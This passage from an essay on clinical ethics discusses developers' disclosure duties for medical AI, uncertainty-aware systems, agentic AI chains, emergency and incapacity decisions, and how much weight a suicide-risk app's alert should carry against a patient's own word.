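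The AMA wants developers to disclose, before anyone buys or uses an AI system, its intended population, its known limits, details of its training data, and evidence that clinical experts have validated it in the setting where doctors will use it. It also says that whoever imposes a gag clause, a contract term that bars users from discussing flaws or harm to patients, should be liable for any harm.

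It is less clear what obliges developers to do all this. Mittelstadt (2021), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Doctor-Patient Relationship*, a report for the Council of Europe, observes that Article 4 of the Oviedo Convention concerns people bound by professional standards, and that nobody knows whether the same standards will bind the companies behind AI systems. He argues that robust testing before use should replace the protection that human expertise provided. That is fair, because a company that wants doctors to rely on its product's advice should accept something like a doctor's duty of care.

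Developers can also make the clinician's duties easier to meet. *Beyond overconfidence* proposes AI systems that measure their own uncertainty, detect patients unlike those in their training data, and pass life-threatening or irreversible decisions to a human even when the case looks straightforward. PE-TER would be a better adviser if it reported that its training data included few patients with kidney disease this severe.

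These features will matter more if software starts to act as well as advise. Ranisch and Salloch (2026), in *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, discuss networks of AI agents that might order tests or adjust doses on their own. Each agent works from the output of the one before it, so an early mistake can grow. A doctor who sees only the final result can't check the steps, so developers would have to build in points where she can stop the process and ask the patient.

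### Emergencies and patients who cannot decide

In an emergency, the duties remain but their timing changes. If a patient arrives unconscious with a massive clot, Dr Parker has no time to study the software's limits. She has to know them before her shift starts, so it matters even more that the hospital has told her. If waiting would be more dangerous than a mistake, she may reasonably act on a well-tested system's advice without first forming her own view. She can write the note afterwards. She still has to consider the patient's values, but only as far as she can learn them quickly, such as by checking whether the patient has refused this treatment in advance or whether a relative knows what the patient would want.

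Once the patient is awake and stable, the decision is hers again. Dr Parker shouldn't continue PE-TER's plan for three months just because nobody had time to question it on the first night.

When a patient lacks capacity for a longer period, a relative or representative has to help the doctor understand what the patient values. The doctor owes that person what she would have owed the patient: the options, the reason for the recommendation, and a question about what the patient would mind most. She shouldn't let the software's advice take the place of the patient's values just because nobody in the room can object to it.

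A psychiatric emergency is harder, because the alert may be a reason to doubt what the patient says. In another scenario from McCradden and colleagues, a patient has agreed to let an app scan his social media for signs of suicide risk. After a day of bad news, he posts an article with a joke about jumping off the balcony, and the app alerts his psychiatrist. He tells her he isn't suicidal, but she still applies for a compulsory hospital evaluation.

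McCradden and colleagues call this testimonial injustice, since the psychiatrist gives the app's alert more weight than what the patient says. Her decision is harder than that suggests, because people who intend to kill themselves sometimes deny it. Suppose that 10 of an app's 1,000 users are in immediate danger, and that it flags 8 of them along with 50 of the other 990. Then only 8 of its 58 alerts, about one in seven, are for people in immediate danger. That is easily enough to justify a phone call and a careful conversation, but it is a much weaker reason to force someone into hospital after he has explained the joke and nothing else about him suggests danger.

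Doctors can go wrong by confusing a patient's authority to decide with her credibility as a witness to her own pain, history and fears. Delirium or severe illness can take away her authority for a time, but her credibility often survives. A confused patient who can't weigh the risks of an anticoagulant may still be right that the last one made her bleed. Dr Parker may have to decide for such a patient, but she should listen to the patient before considering PE-TER's advice.
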